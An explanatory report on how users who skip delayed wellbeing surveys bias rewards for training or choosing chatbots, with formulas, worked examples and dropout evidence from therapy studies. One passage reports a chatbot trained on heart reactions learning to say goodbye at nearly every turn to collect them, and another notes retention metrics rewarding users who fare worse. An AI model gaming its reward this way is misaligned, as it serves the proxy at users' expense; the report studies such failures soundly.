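# How dropout from follow-up surveys biases wellbeing rewards for conversational AI

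## What a delayed wellbeing reward is and how answers go missing

A follow-up reward is a wellbeing score that a chatbot's developer collects from users days to months after a conversation, then uses to train the chatbot or choose between versions of it. Researchers have proposed such rewards because the signals developers use now, such as a thumbs-up on a single reply, record whether someone liked an answer, which can be a poor guide to whether it helped them. But many users never answer the follow-up survey. If those users tended to fare worse than the ones who answered, the average of the collected scores overstates how well people are doing, and a model trained on those scores learns mostly from users for whom things went well.

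### From a conversation to a reward

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, and training shifts it toward the actions that earn higher scores, called rewards. The rule that picks the action is called the policy. In a chatbot, the policy is the language model, which picks what to say. People can't rate every reply a model produces during training, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the score a person would have given. Lambert's (2025) textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) follows the usual order of work, in which developers teach a language model to follow instructions, train the reward model, and then train the policy to earn higher scores from it.

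A follow-up reward is based on a survey the user answers some time after the conversation. Suppose a woman talks to a chatbot about whether to leave her job. The developer stores the conversation and the version of the model she talked to, waits four weeks, and sends her a short questionnaire about how she has been feeling. She scores 60 out of 100, and the developer uses that score as the reward. If she also filled in the questionnaire when she signed up and scored 48, the developer might use the gain of 12 instead.

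The simplest way to use these scores is to choose between models. The developer randomly assigns users to two candidate models, averages the follow-up scores in each group and releases the model with the higher average. Training a model on the scores is harder. The developer pairs each stored conversation with the score that arrived four weeks later, fits a reward model to the pairs, and adjusts the policy toward replies for which the reward model predicts a high score. But each score reflects the combined effect of dozens of replies, along with everything else that happened to the woman in March. Machine learning researchers call this the credit-assignment problem, and it makes delayed rewards noisy even when everybody answers.

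When a user doesn't answer the survey, selection and training both proceed without them unless the developer arranges otherwise. If R is a user's score and O=1 means that the developer observed it, then the developer chooses between the two models by comparing E[R | O=1], the average over respondents, but cares about E[R], the average over everyone who talked to the model. The reward model's training set has the same gap, because nonrespondents' conversations have no scores.

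Clinicians and survey researchers already have questionnaires that could supply R. These are the ones that come up most often in the evidence on dropout:

| Instrument | Content | Range | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire) | Nine symptoms of depression, each rated 0 to 3 | 0 to 27 | Lower |
| GAD-7 (Generalized Anxiety Disorder scale) | Seven symptoms of anxiety, each rated 0 to 3 | 0 to 21 | Lower |
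| WHO-5 (World Health Organization Well-Being Index) | Five positive statements, such as feeling cheerful, each rated 0 to 5 | 0 to 25, usually multiplied by four to give 0 to 100 | Higher |

Higher scores on the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 mean worse symptoms, so a developer who used either as a reward would have to reverse its sign. Clinicians commonly read a score of 10 or more on either one as at least moderate symptoms, and a WHO-5 score of 50 or below as a reason to check for depression. All three questionnaires ask about the previous two weeks, so a survey on day 28 doesn't cover the first two weeks after the conversation.

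### The case for waiting

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) observe that models typically learn to win approval in brief, isolated interactions, but people then use them over long periods. In *Position*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) make the fullest argument for changing the objective. They don't object to using immediate approval for coding or summarizing, where a user can judge the result right away. They are concerned about advice on relationships, habits and hard decisions, where the answer a person wants to hear often differs from the one that serves them. In their example, a user keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. Replying that the other person is probably just busy is fine once. Repeated over weeks, that reply can delay an honest look at the situation, and ratings of single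 replies don't penalize this effect.

Some evidence suggests that users can approve of conversations that may harm them. Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, examined 1.5 million conversations for what it calls disempowerment, in which an AI influences someone's beliefs, values or actions so heavily that it compromises their judgment. Conversations with the potential for severe disempowerment were rare, from about one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 depending on the subject, but users tended to view potentially disempowering exchanges favorably. A reward based on their ratings would have encouraged more such exchanges.

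As a remedy, Anderson and colleagues want providers to offer at least one opt-in mode optimized for long-term wellbeing. Providers would use follow-ups days or weeks later first for evaluation and then, once validated, as training signals. The researchers rank the possible signals by the resources they require. Markers in a single reply that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as whether it invites the user to take another person's perspective, require the least. Models that predict a conversation's eventual outcome from its early part require more, and direct comparisons between whole conversations, which favor those that end in less regret, require the most. Every option needs follow-up answers, because even the single-reply markers must be validated against later outcomes.

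Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) make a similar proposal in the Google-led paper *Long-term Measurements*, starting from the problem of measurement. They note that ten mentions of depressive thoughts in one conversation may reflect curiosity, while ten mentions spread over ten weekly sessions may indicate that a person is at higher risk. They call for datasets that follow people over long periods, and for ways to turn the resulting measures into constraints or numerical feedback for fine-tuning. One method they discuss would estimate a user's psychological state from the text of conversations, without a questionnaire. They warn that such estimates are weak approximations without careful validation, and that a user who doesn't mention a symptom may still have it. The method would also have no new text to analyze once a user stopped writing.

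Mitchell and colleagues list attrition, the loss of people from follow-up measurement, among the limits of controlled studies, because participants have to keep to a schedule for weeks. Anderson and colleagues address the objection that follow-ups can be biased and sparse. They agree that measurement is difficult, but reply that the current alternative is to optimize for engagement and retention, whose long-run effects nobody audits. That comparison is fair, but it doesn't show how much a biased follow-up improves on an unaudited proxy. They also prefer opt-in follow-ups, which is sensible for privacy but adds a stage of selection, because some users never enroll and some who enroll never answer.

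### What developers have documented

Developers run long-term surveys and train chatbots on signals from users, but as of early December 2026, none appears to have publicly described training a chatbot on wellbeing surveys taken weeks after the conversation.

The surveys are research projects. OpenAI combined an automated analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions with user surveys, while the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week randomized trial with nearly 1,000 participants. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) relates the wellbeing of about 2,000 Claude users to how they use AI. *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company surveyed 2,192 people in March and followed up with 624 of them in September. The follow-up shows that a developer can already link a survey taken months later to records of use. Calculating the dropout rate would require knowing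 how many of the 2,192 people the company invited back.

When developers do optimize for a delayed outcome, it is usually whether people come back. The main metric at Chai Research, which makes a companion chatbot, was the share of new users who still send at least one message on day 30. This month-long follow-up has no missing data, because the company's servers record who wrote and who did not. But it measures use, so a user who feels worse and leans on the chatbot more would count as a success. The closest case in mental health is Ash, a therapy chatbot from the startup Slingshot AI. *Training Ash, Slingshot AI’s foundation LLM for psychology*, a page by Nebius, the cloud company that hosts the training, describes a reward that combines comparisons by clinical experts, which carry the most weight, with user ratings, returns to the app and cues in users' language. Slingshot AI's launch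 announcement, *Slingshot Launches Ash, the First AI Designed for Therapy*, refers to "immediate and longer-term signals" without specifying the longer-term ones. Neither mentions a follow-up survey as part of the reward.

Meta has documented the closest thing to training on voluntary answers, though with a much shorter delay. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart-shaped "Love" reaction that people can attach to a message from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one. The team trained a reward model on a million examples, selected so that 10% had a heart, and then optimized the chatbot against it alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. With the heaviest weight on hearts, the rate of Love reactions rose by 28% in a live test. The model also learned from the circumstances in which people chose to give feedback.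 People tend to leave a heart as they close a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. After training, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the model said goodbye at every turn.

Han and colleagues counted every message without a heart as a 0. This is defensible for an emoji, because no data is missing when a message has no heart. But a user who leaves a survey blank still has some level of wellbeing, which the developer doesn't know. Filling in 0 would give every such user the worst possible score on the WHO-5 and no symptoms on the PHQ-9.

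The reason nobody reports training on later surveys may be partly technical. Han and colleagues caution that very long-term signals, even user retention, can be much harder to model than reactions. In *CharacterFlywheel*, a second Meta team (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) improved social chat models for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger through 15 versions. Their main reward came from trained annotators. They kept two user signals for selecting training data, one of which was whether a person continued the conversation within ten minutes. Their live comparisons ran for seven days.

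### Why an answer does not arrive

A missing follow-up score appears as an empty cell in a developer's database, but quite different events can leave that cell empty, and they call for different treatment.

A user may have stopped using the product, which companies call churn. Churn and attrition often coincide. If the survey appears only inside the app, churn leads to attrition by design, because someone who has deleted the app cannot see the questionnaire. If the survey comes by email or text message, a person who left in the first week can still answer in the fourth. Leaving also doesn't show how someone is doing, since a person who solved a problem and left produces the same log as one who left because the advice made matters worse. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) describes less time in the product as often a sign that it worked, but also treats regular returns as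 a sign of usefulness.

A user may also ignore one survey but keep chatting every day. This is the mildest case, because the developer still has fresh conversations and can ask again next month. It is more serious when a user withdraws from all contact by unsubscribing or revoking consent. The developer must respect that decision and can't follow up with reminders or phone calls, so the score will stay unknown no matter how much the developer spends on research.

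Finally, some people are unable to answer. A survey could in principle have measured the wellbeing of a user in a psychiatric ward, and that score is probably among those that matter most. A user who has died has no later wellbeing score, which statisticians call truncation by death. The developer has to decide how a death should count in the reward, which is a question of values rather than missing data. A developer who only averages respondents' scores makes this decision by default, and treats users who died the same as users who never opened the survey email.

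### Three kinds of missingness

Why a cell is empty matters because the reason may be related to the missing number. The standard terms for that relationship go back to the statistician Donald Rubin's 1976 paper *Inference and Missing Data*, which examines when an analyst can ignore the process that caused the gaps. Rubin defined "missing at random" in that paper, and the full set of three labels came into use later. X stands for everything the developer has recorded about a user, including the conversations, the model version, any earlier survey and the pattern of use.

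Scores are missing completely at random when the chance of answering depends on neither the score nor the recorded information, so that P(O=1 | R, X) = P(O=1). This would happen if a fault in the mail system lost every tenth invitation, regardless of the addressee. The developer gets fewer answers and a less precise average, but the people who answered are still a fair sample of everyone.

Answers are missing at random when the chance of answering may depend on the recorded information but, given that information, does not depend on the score: P(O=1 | R, X) = P(O=1 | X). Despite the name, the gaps can be highly patterned. Suppose people who had one short conversation answer far less often than people who had twenty, and also feel worse on average, but among people with the same number of conversations, the happy and the unhappy answer equally often. The respondent mean is then too high. The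 developer can correct it because the logs show how many people had each number of conversations, and the respondents in each group are representative of that group.

Scores are missing not at random when the chance of answering still depends on the unseen score after the developer accounts for all the recorded information. Suppose two users are the same age, gave the same answers to the first survey and had similar conversations. In the third week, both stop chatting. One has become depressed and doesn't open the survey because everything feels like an effort. The other feels fine and fills it in. Their logs look the same, so a developer who uses the second user's answer to fill in the first user's missing score will wrongly record that both feel fine.

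Whether answers are missing at random depends on both the survey and the developer's records. If the developer had sent a one-question check-in during the third week and both users had replied, the depression would have been part of X, and the same silence might have counted as missing at random. The developer can't tell from the follow-up scores which case applies, because that would require the scores of the people who didn't answer.

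## How selective silence changes the measured average

A short formula gives the exact difference between the respondent mean and the true mean for any pattern of nonresponse. The difference depends on how strongly responding is associated with wellbeing and on the share of users who respond.

### The size of the error

Give O the value 1 for a user who answers the follow-up survey and 0 for one who doesn't. Multiplying each score R by O keeps the scores of the people who answered and turns the rest into zeros. Dividing the average of those products by the share of users who answered gives the respondent mean:

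E[R | O=1] = E[R × O] / P(O=1)

Covariance is a standard measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. For R and O it equals E[R × O] − E[R] × P(O=1). Solving that for E[R × O], substituting the result into the first equation and subtracting E[R] from both sides gives the bias:

E[R | O=1] − E[R] = Cov(R, O) / P(O=1)

The covariance between answering and score is positive when people with high scores answer more often, which makes the respondent mean too high. It is zero when answering is unrelated to the score, and negative when people with low scores answer more often. The bias is this covariance divided by the response rate, so the same covariance produces a larger bias when fewer people answer.

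Bethlehem (2020), in *Working with Response Probabilities*, splits the covariance into parts that are easier to interpret. The bias is approximately the correlation between people's probabilities of answering if asked and the outcome, times the standard deviation of each, divided by the average probability. (A standard deviation is the typical distance of a set of numbers from their average.) If everyone is equally likely to answer, a survey has no bias even when only 10% of people respond. But a lower response rate increases the maximum possible bias. Bethlehem calculates that this maximum is about 0.8 standard deviations of the outcome at a response rate of 60%. For a Dutch web survey completed by 170,000 volunteers, about 1.3% of the country's adults, it is 8.6 standard deviations. If scores on a 0-to-100 questionnaire had a standard deviation of 20 points, that would be about 172 points,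 which is more than the largest error possible on the scale.

### Two models and the wrong winner

Suppose a developer randomly assigns 1,000 users to Model A and 1,000 to Model B. Four weeks later, every user either fares well and scores 70 or fares badly and scores 30. Model A has 800 users who fare well and 200 who fare badly, for a true mean of 62. Model B has 700 who fare well and 300 who fare badly, for a true mean of 58, four points lower than Model A's.

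Among Model A's users, 60% of those faring well answer the survey and 50% of those faring badly do. The developer receives 480 scores of 70 and 100 scores of 30, which average 63.1. Among Model B's users, 60% of those faring well answer but only 20% of those faring badly do, perhaps because people who felt let down by B deleted the app. The developer receives 420 scores of 70 and 60 scores of 30, which average 65.0, and so releases Model B.

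With only two possible scores, the covariance is the product of the share faring well, the share faring badly, the gap between the scores, and the gap between the two groups' response rates. For Model B that is 0.7 × 0.3 × 40 × 0.4 = 3.36, and dividing by B's overall response rate of 0.48 gives a bias of 7.0 points. The same calculation for Model A gives 0.64 / 0.58, or 1.1 points. B's bias is 5.9 points larger than A's, which exceeds its true deficit of 4 points, so B's measured average is higher.

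| | Answer rate, faring well | Answer rate, faring badly | Overall response | True mean | Respondent mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 50% | 58% | 62 | 63.1 |
| Model B | 60% | 20% | 48% | 58 | 65.0 |
| Model B, with more answers from users faring well | 74.3% | 20% | 58% | 58 | 65.9 |

### Why more answers of the same kind don't help

The bias does not depend on the number of users. If Model B had a million users who behaved in the same way, the developer would receive 480,000 scores, and they would still average 65.0. Only the margin of error would shrink, with the usual 95% interval narrowing from about 63.8–66.2 with 480 scores to about 64.96–65.04 with 480,000. Both intervals exclude the true value of 58, but the narrower one makes the wrong estimate look far more certain. A larger survey also makes the false difference between models look more certain. B's false lead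 of 1.9 points is just large enough to be statistically significant at the 5% level with 1,000 users per model, and it would look conclusive with 100,000.

A similar bias appeared in surveys of COVID-19 vaccination. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official counts of first doses. A survey of Facebook users drew about 250,000 responses a week, and by May 2021 its estimate was 17 percentage points too high. At its worst, it was no more accurate than a simple random sample of fewer than ten people. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per wave was 14 points too high. An online panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by mail from a list of postal addresses, was off by about 4 points, and its margin of error covered the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

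Bradley and colleagues break such errors down with a version of the covariance formula:

error = correlation between responding and the outcome × √((N − n) / n) × standard deviation of the outcome

Here N is the size of the population and n is the number of respondents. The middle term depends only on the fraction of people who responded, so 480 respondents out of 1,000 users and 480,000 out of a million both give 1.04.

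A developer whose survey gets the level wrong can't count on it to get trends or rankings right. The vaccine surveys' errors grew from a few points in January to 14 and 17 in May, so the rise in vaccination they measured was wrong too. In March, the Facebook survey's ranking of the states barely agreed with the official one, with a rank correlation of 0.31 (1 is perfect agreement). By May the correlation had risen to 0.78, even though the estimates themselves were further off. Some of this error came from who uses Facebook, a problem that a developer who can invite every user doesn't have, but that developer still faces selective answering.

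### Equal response rates with unequal selection

In the example, Model B's response rate is ten points lower than Model A's, and a careful developer would notice. Suppose the developer sends B's users a reminder that brings in another 100 answers, all from people who are faring well. The response rate among those people rises from 60% to 74.3%, and B now has 580 answers, the same number as A. The reminder has closed the visible gap in response rates, but it has also raised B's respondent mean to 65.9 and increased the bias from 7.0 points to 7.9. The US National Academies note in a report on survey nonresponse that extraordinary efforts to win over reluctant people may even increase the bias of some estimates.

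Ghanem, Hirshleifer and Ortiz-Becerra (2022), in *Testing Attrition Bias in Field Experiments*, explain why equal response rates are weak evidence that dropout hasn't biased a comparison. Some users would answer the survey whether they got model A or model B, some would never answer, some would answer only under A, and some only under B. The two response rates are equal whenever the last two groups are the same size, even if they contain completely different people. One of their examples is a remedial mathematics program in public schools. The program keeps struggling pupils who would otherwise drop out, but the larger classes lead parents of strong pupils to move them to private schools. If these two groups are equally large, each arm loses the same number of pupils, but the pupils who remain in the program are weaker than those who remain without it.

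Unequal response rates can also be harmless. If 60% of Model A's users and 40% of Model B's answered, regardless of how they were faring, the respondent means would be 62 and 58, which are the correct values. Comparing response rates is nevertheless the most common check. In a review of field experiments in economics, Ghanem and colleagues found that 79% of the experiments with at least 1% attrition tested whether the arms had lost different proportions of people, while 61% tested whether they had lost different kinds of people.

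### When the errors cancel and when they reverse

A developer who only wants to pick the better model can tolerate bias if it is the same for both models. Suppose Models A and B each had 700 users faring well and 300 faring badly, and 60% of the first group and 20% of the second answered the survey. Both respondent means would be 65.0. The developer would correctly conclude that the models were equally good, but 65 would overstate users' average wellbeing.

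The biases cancel only partly when one model really is better. Suppose Model A has its original 800 and 200 users, but they answer at B's rates of 60% and 20%. Its respondent mean becomes 66.9, against 65.0 for B. A still scores higher, but its lead shrinks from 4 points to 1.9 because nonresponse removes fewer badly-off users from its average. When there are only two possible scores and people with the same score answer at the same rate under both models, the better model always stays ahead. The size of its lead is still unreliable, which matters if the developer is weighing an improvement in wellbeing against cost or speed.

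Random assignment makes the two groups of users alike at the start, but they may not be equally likely to answer four weeks later, because the model they talked to may affect that. If similar people answer in both groups, the comparison is valid for that kind of person but may not extend to anyone else. Ghanem and colleagues show this with Progresa, a Mexican program that paid poor families to keep their children in school. About 87% of the children researchers could still find at follow-up had been in school at the start, compared with about 61% of those they couldn't find. Both figures were nearly the same with and without the payments. The measured effect on enrollment is therefore credible for children like those who stayed in the data, but the researchers rejected the assumption needed to extend it to all the children.

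Dropout can also lower the measured average. Suppose Model A solves people's problems and they move on, so that only 30% of the users who fare well answer the survey, while 50% of those who fare badly still do. The developer receives 240 scores of 70 and 100 scores of 30, and A's respondent mean is 58.2, almost four points below the true mean. Ghanem and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which everyone who benefits from a training program moves away and the people who remain show no effect. A developer who assumes that dropout always raises a model's average would correct this in the wrong direction.

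### What a baseline comparison can miss

If the developer surveyed users when they signed up, it can compare the early scores of people who later answered the follow-up with those of people who didn't. A difference between the groups is a useful warning of bias, but finding no difference is much weaker evidence that the silence is harmless.

Suppose all 2,000 users in the example scored 50 at sign-up. Respondents and nonrespondents then have identical baselines under both models, so no test on those scores could find a difference. Model B's respondent mean is still 7 points too high, because the two groups diverged only after sign-up. Some users lost a job or fell ill. Others took bad advice from the chatbot, and the sign-up survey can't measure that harm because users completed it before using the model.

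Ghanem and colleagues make the same point algebraically. In their example, a person's initial outcome depends only on ability, while the later outcome also depends on the cost of the person's time. If the people who remain in the two arms have similar ability but different time costs, the arms look similar at baseline but the follow-up comparison is biased. They advise researchers to ask whether the causes of the outcome may have changed since baseline, and to add baseline variables likely to matter later. For a chatbot, those might include money worries or how much support a user has at home, but adding them helps only with causes that someone thought to ask about.

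No test can settle whether nonresponse depends on the missing scores. *Trial arm outcome variance difference after dropout* (Hazewinkel, Tilling and colleagues, 2023) proposes using a difference between trial arms in the spread of observed scores as an indirect warning sign. The method assumes that a treatment shifts everyone's score by the same amount, so it is poorly suited to a chatbot that helps some users and harms others.

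### Published attrition thresholds

Some reviewers of randomized trials have published rules for how much attrition they accept. The What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews education research for the US Department of Education, combines overall and differential attrition. Overall attrition is the percentage of all randomized participants who have no outcome score. Differential attrition is the difference between the two arms' attrition rates, in percentage points. *The WWC Attrition Standard* (Deke, 2017) lists federal reviews of home visiting and teen pregnancy prevention among the others with attrition standards.

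The What Works Clearinghouse's *Assessing Attrition Bias* explains the statistical model behind the rule. Each participant has an unseen propensity to respond, which follows a bell curve, and responds if it exceeds a cutoff. The outcome has some correlation, α, with that propensity. In an arm with response rate P, respondents then score above the arm's true average by

α × (height of the bell curve at the cutoff) / P

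standard deviations. The bias in a comparison is the difference between the two arms' values, so it can come from a difference in response rates or from a difference in α. With 60% responding in both arms, for instance, correlations of 0.71 and 0.45 produce a bias of 0.17 standard deviations.

The Clearinghouse tolerates a bias of up to 0.05 standard deviations, which for an average pupil is about two percentile points on a national test. It then has to assume values for α. Its cautious boundary uses 0.45 in one arm and 0.39 in the other, and its optimistic boundary uses 0.27 and 0.22. The 2022 handbook of the What Works Clearinghouse lists the largest gap between arms that each boundary allows:

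| Overall attrition | Largest gap, cautious | Largest gap, optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.3 points | 10.9 points |
| 20% | 5.4 points | 10.0 points |
| 42% | 2.3 points | 5.6 points |
| 47% | 1.5 points | 4.4 points |
| 57% | 0.0 points | 2.1 points |

The handbook calls for the cautious boundary when a program could affect whether people stay, as a dropout prevention program could. A chatbot that users can abandon at any time surely belongs in that category.

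The original comparison of Models A and B has 47% attrition overall and a gap of 10 points, so it fails under either boundary. The thresholds flag trials that lost many people, or many more from one arm than from the other. The version with equal response rates has 42% attrition and no gap, which is well within both boundaries, but its result is still off by 6.8 points, or about 0.39 standard deviations, nearly eight times the tolerance. In the Clearinghouse's model, that pattern would correspond to an α of roughly 0.64 for Model B and 0.10 for Model A, while even the cautious boundary allows for a difference of only 0.06 between the two.

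That allowance may be reasonable for schools. The What Works Clearinghouse compared its assumptions with three education trials and found correlations of 0.28 or less, which differed between arms by at most 0.06. But it couldn't observe the later scores of pupils who had gone missing, so it used their baseline scores, which can't reflect differences that arose between pupils after the trial began. A wellbeing survey also differs from a reading test because a low mood can itself be the reason for not answering.

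Under the What Works Clearinghouse rules, a trial that fails the threshold can still meet the standards "with reservations" if the participants who remain in the two arms were similar at baseline. If every user scored 50 at sign-up, the original comparison of A and B would satisfy that condition, even though it ranks the worse model higher.

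## Who stops answering in therapy services and mental health surveys

A survey can't show how its nonrespondents are doing, but a few research teams have found other evidence. Some had a second questionnaire that the same people did answer, or reached them months later. Others looked at the last surveys people answered before they stopped. These teams studied therapy patients and members of the public rather than chatbot users, but with questionnaires much like those a developer would send. In most of the studies, the people who stopped answering had improved less or were getting worse. In several large cohorts, though, distressed people were no more likely to drop out than anyone else.

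### Two sets of forms for the same patients

The pilot of England's Improving Access to Psychological Therapies program provides the clearest comparison. In 2006 the National Health Service opened new services for depression and anxiety in Doncaster, in Yorkshire, and Newham, in inner London. *Improving access to psychological therapy* (Clark, Layard and colleagues, 2009) evaluated their first 13 months. Patients filled in the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 at every session, so when someone stopped coming, the service still had scores from the last visit. Patients were also given two forms on a more conventional schedule, at the first assessment, at every sixth session and at the end of treatment. One was the CORE-OM, a broad measure of psychological symptoms, and the other asked about employment.

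| | Doncaster | Newham |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who attended at least twice and had finished | 1,654 | 249 |
| With final PHQ-9 and GAD-7 scores, asked for every session | 99.6% | 88.3% |
| With a final CORE-OM, asked for occasionally | 6% | 56% |
| With a final employment form, asked for occasionally | 27% | 54% |
| Answered a survey about 42 weeks after treatment | 51% of 893 invited | 36% of 165 invited |

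Because nearly everyone had session scores, Clark and colleagues could see how patients without the conventional forms had done. In all but one comparison, those patients had improved significantly less than patients with complete forms. The exception was depression in Doncaster when patients were divided by whether they had completed the CORE-OM at both the start and end of treatment, which only 92 people there had done. On average, patients with complete forms improved 1.72 times as much, measured in standard deviations, with a range from 1.09 to 2.47. *Implementing NICE guidelines for the psychological treatment of depression and anxiety disorders* (Clark, 2011) reports that Newham patients who lacked a final CORE-OM had improved less than half as much as those who completed one.

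These figures allow a rough estimate of the bias. The 221 Newham patients with PHQ-9 scores improved by an average of 7.1 points, from 15.3 to 8.2. The 140 patients with a complete CORE-OM were presumably among them. If the other 81 improved less than half as much, then the 140 improved by at least 8.7 points on average and the 81 by at most 4.3. A clinic with scores for only the 140 would therefore have overstated its patients' average improvement by at least 1.6 points, or more than a fifth.

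Much of this gap probably comes from people leaving before the form was due. Patients with complete forms had attended significantly more sessions at both sites, and Doncaster patients attended only 4.9 on average. The CORE-OM was given again at the sixth session, so someone who quit after the third never reached it. An in-app survey on day 28 would miss users who had already left in the same way, but the therapy data are weaker evidence about an emailed survey.

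The session scores have limits too. They record how a patient felt at the last visit, so if a patient quit in week three, the clinic wouldn't know whether they had recovered or relapsed by week eight. The scores also leave out people who came only once, and Doncaster had 571 of them. The national program still kept the method. Fonagy and Clark (2015), in *Update on the Improving Access to Psychological Therapies programme in England*, put its coverage at 97% of patients who finish treatment, compared with less than 40% in earlier services.

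Once treatment ended, the clinics could no longer collect answers at sessions, so in early 2008 they mailed questionnaires to former patients and phoned those who hadn't replied. Still, about half of those invited in Doncaster and nearly two-thirds in Newham didn't answer. Among those who answered, the average PHQ-9 score had risen from 7.4 at the end of treatment to 8.7 in Doncaster and 8.5 in Newham, so they had kept most of their gains.

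It is unknown whether patients who didn't respond kept their gains. In Newham, respondents had finished treatment with scores similar to those of other patients. In Doncaster, Clark and colleagues found that respondents had finished with significantly lower depression scores than the full sample, although the published averages hardly differ (7.4 for respondents and 7.5 for all treated patients). These scores were recorded before the 42-week gap, so they can't show whether some patients relapsed during it and then didn't respond.

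### Online therapy and the people who came back

Online therapy is closer to a chatbot, because a patient can leave by not logging in. *Wish You Were Here* (Karin, Dear and colleagues, 2018) pooled three Australian trials of online cognitive behavioral therapy, which teaches people to change unhelpful habits of thought and behavior. The 820 participants had access to five lessons over eight weeks. At the end, 138 (17%) didn't complete the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, despite reminder emails and attempts to phone them.

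The number of lessons a participant had opened was by far the best predictor of who went missing. Only 4% of those who opened all five lessons were missing at the end, compared with 75% of those who opened just one. Initial depression was a weaker predictor. Each extra point on the PHQ-9 raised the odds of going missing by about 8%. The number of lessons opened also predicted improvement. Depression scores fell by an estimated 49% among participants who opened all five and 21% among those who opened only one, though the margin of error for the latter group included no improvement.

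Three months later, 55 of the 138 missing people answered a follow-up survey. Karin and colleagues tested their statistical models against these people's PHQ-9 scores, which averaged 8.1. A model that assumed missing people were like everyone else predicted 5.9, which made them look considerably healthier than they were. The closest models accounted for both initial depression and the number of lessons opened, and predicted about 7.5.

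The same group then studied ordinary patients rather than trial volunteers. *Predictors, Outcomes, and Statistical Solutions of Missing Cases in Web-Based Psychotherapy* (Karin, Crane and colleagues, 2021) analyzed 6,701 patients of the MindSpot Clinic, a national online service in Australia. At week eight, 36% were missing. The rate was 10% among those who completed all five lessons and 95% among those who completed one. The table compares the average PHQ-9 scores that different methods assign to the missing people in the two studies.

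| Method of filling in the missing scores | Trials (2018) | Routine care (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Assume missing people are like everyone else | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| Adjust for age | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| Adjust for initial depression | 6.6 | 6.9 |
| Adjust for lessons completed | 6.9 | 8.1 |
| Adjust for initial symptoms and lessons completed | 7.5 | 8.8 |
| Reuse each person's last available score | 10.0 | 10.4 |
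| Reuse each person's initial score | 13.8 | 13.1 |
| Measured three months later in 55 missing people | 8.1 | Not measured |

Adjusting for age or gender made almost no difference in either study, so a developer would probably gain little by reweighting survey answers to match the age and gender of all users. Reusing old scores instead underestimated improvement, because it assumes that people stop improving when they stop answering. The 55 people who came back had improved from an average of 13.7 to 8.1, though they benefited less on average than other participants.

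Of the two studies, only the 2018 one has measured outcomes, and its 55 scores allow only a rough test. The 95% interval around their average runs from 6.5 to 10.1, and the scores arrived three months late. The other 83 missing people answered neither survey. Karin and colleagues argue that the 55 can represent them because the two groups had similar initial depression and didn't differ on any other recorded characteristic. They also conclude that the scores were not missing not at random, because their adjusted models succeeded. That conclusion goes too far, because the models came close for people who eventually answered, which is weak evidence about people who never did.

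In the 2021 study, the researchers used models to estimate the missing patients' outcomes. They could show that the models disagreed, but not which one was right. If the adjusted figure of 8.8 for the missing patients is correct, the true average for all patients was about 7.2, and the respondent mean of 6.3 made them look 0.9 points less depressed than they were. But only about 26 of the 513 patients who completed just one lesson answered the final survey, and the model's estimate for the other 487 relies heavily on those 26. If they answered because they were feeling better than the rest, 8.8 is still too low.

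### Getting worse before going silent

People may stop answering because they were distressed from the start or because they got worse later, and a sign-up survey can't record the later change.

*Uncovering survivorship bias in longitudinal mental health surveys during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Czeisler, Wiley and colleagues, 2021) begins with a disagreement between surveys. A British study that followed the same people through 2020 found that anxiety and depression declined after the spring, while American surveys that drew fresh samples found that both stayed high. The British analysis had excluded 38.5% of its respondents because they hadn't completed several follow-ups. Czeisler and colleagues suspected that this exclusion might explain part of the difference.

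Researchers surveyed 4,039 American adults in April 2020, using two questions each for anxiety and depression, and invited them back in May, June and September. Only 23% answered all four surveys, and 42% answered just the first. Among people aged 18 to 24, 76% answered only once, compared with 12% of those aged 65 or older. Even after the researchers weighted each group to match the population by age, gender and race, 24.3% of the people who answered once had depressive symptoms in April, compared with 15.9% of those who answered all four times.

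The trends also differed. Among people who answered every survey, the share with anxiety symptoms fell from 16.4% in April to 13.3% in May and 11.1% in June, while the share with depressive symptoms barely changed, from 12.9% to 13.8%. Among those who answered only in April and May, the share with anxiety symptoms rose from 25.8% to 28.6%, which could be chance, and the share with depressive symptoms rose from 21.4% to 27.5%, which is unlikely to be chance. An analyst who kept only the complete records would have seen anxiety fall and depression stay about the same.

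Czeisler and colleagues tested whether people's mental health worsened before they dropped out by taking everyone who had answered in both April and May and checking who took part in June and September. After adjusting for age, gender, race, education and income, people with new anxiety symptoms in May had 1.68 times the odds of taking part less, compared with people who had no symptoms in either month. For new depressive symptoms, the figure was 1.56. People whose symptoms had cleared up by May were no more likely to drop out than people who had no symptoms in either month.

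This is the best evidence in these studies that getting worse itself predicts not responding, but it doesn't separate getting worse from simply feeling bad. People with anxiety symptoms in both months also had 1.37 times the odds of not taking part, and the difference between new and lasting symptoms was not statistically significant. Lasting depressive symptoms had no clear effect on participation.

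The analysis also needed two answers from each person. Someone who became depressed in late April and ignored the May survey could not count as a new case, no matter how many such people there were. A developer who surveys users at sign-up and again after four weeks is worse off than Czeisler and colleagues, because a user who skips the follow-up has only a sign-up score.

### Cohorts in which distress did not predict dropout

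Some large studies found no link between early distress and dropout. Finne, Christensen and Knardahl (2014), in *Psychological and Social Work Factors as Predictors of Mental Distress*, surveyed employees of 48 Norwegian organizations and invited them again about two years later. Of the first-survey respondents who were invited again, 3,644 answered and 1,760 did not. In the first survey, 11.9% of those who stayed and 13.0% of those who dropped out scored above the cutoff for serious distress, a difference that could easily be chance.

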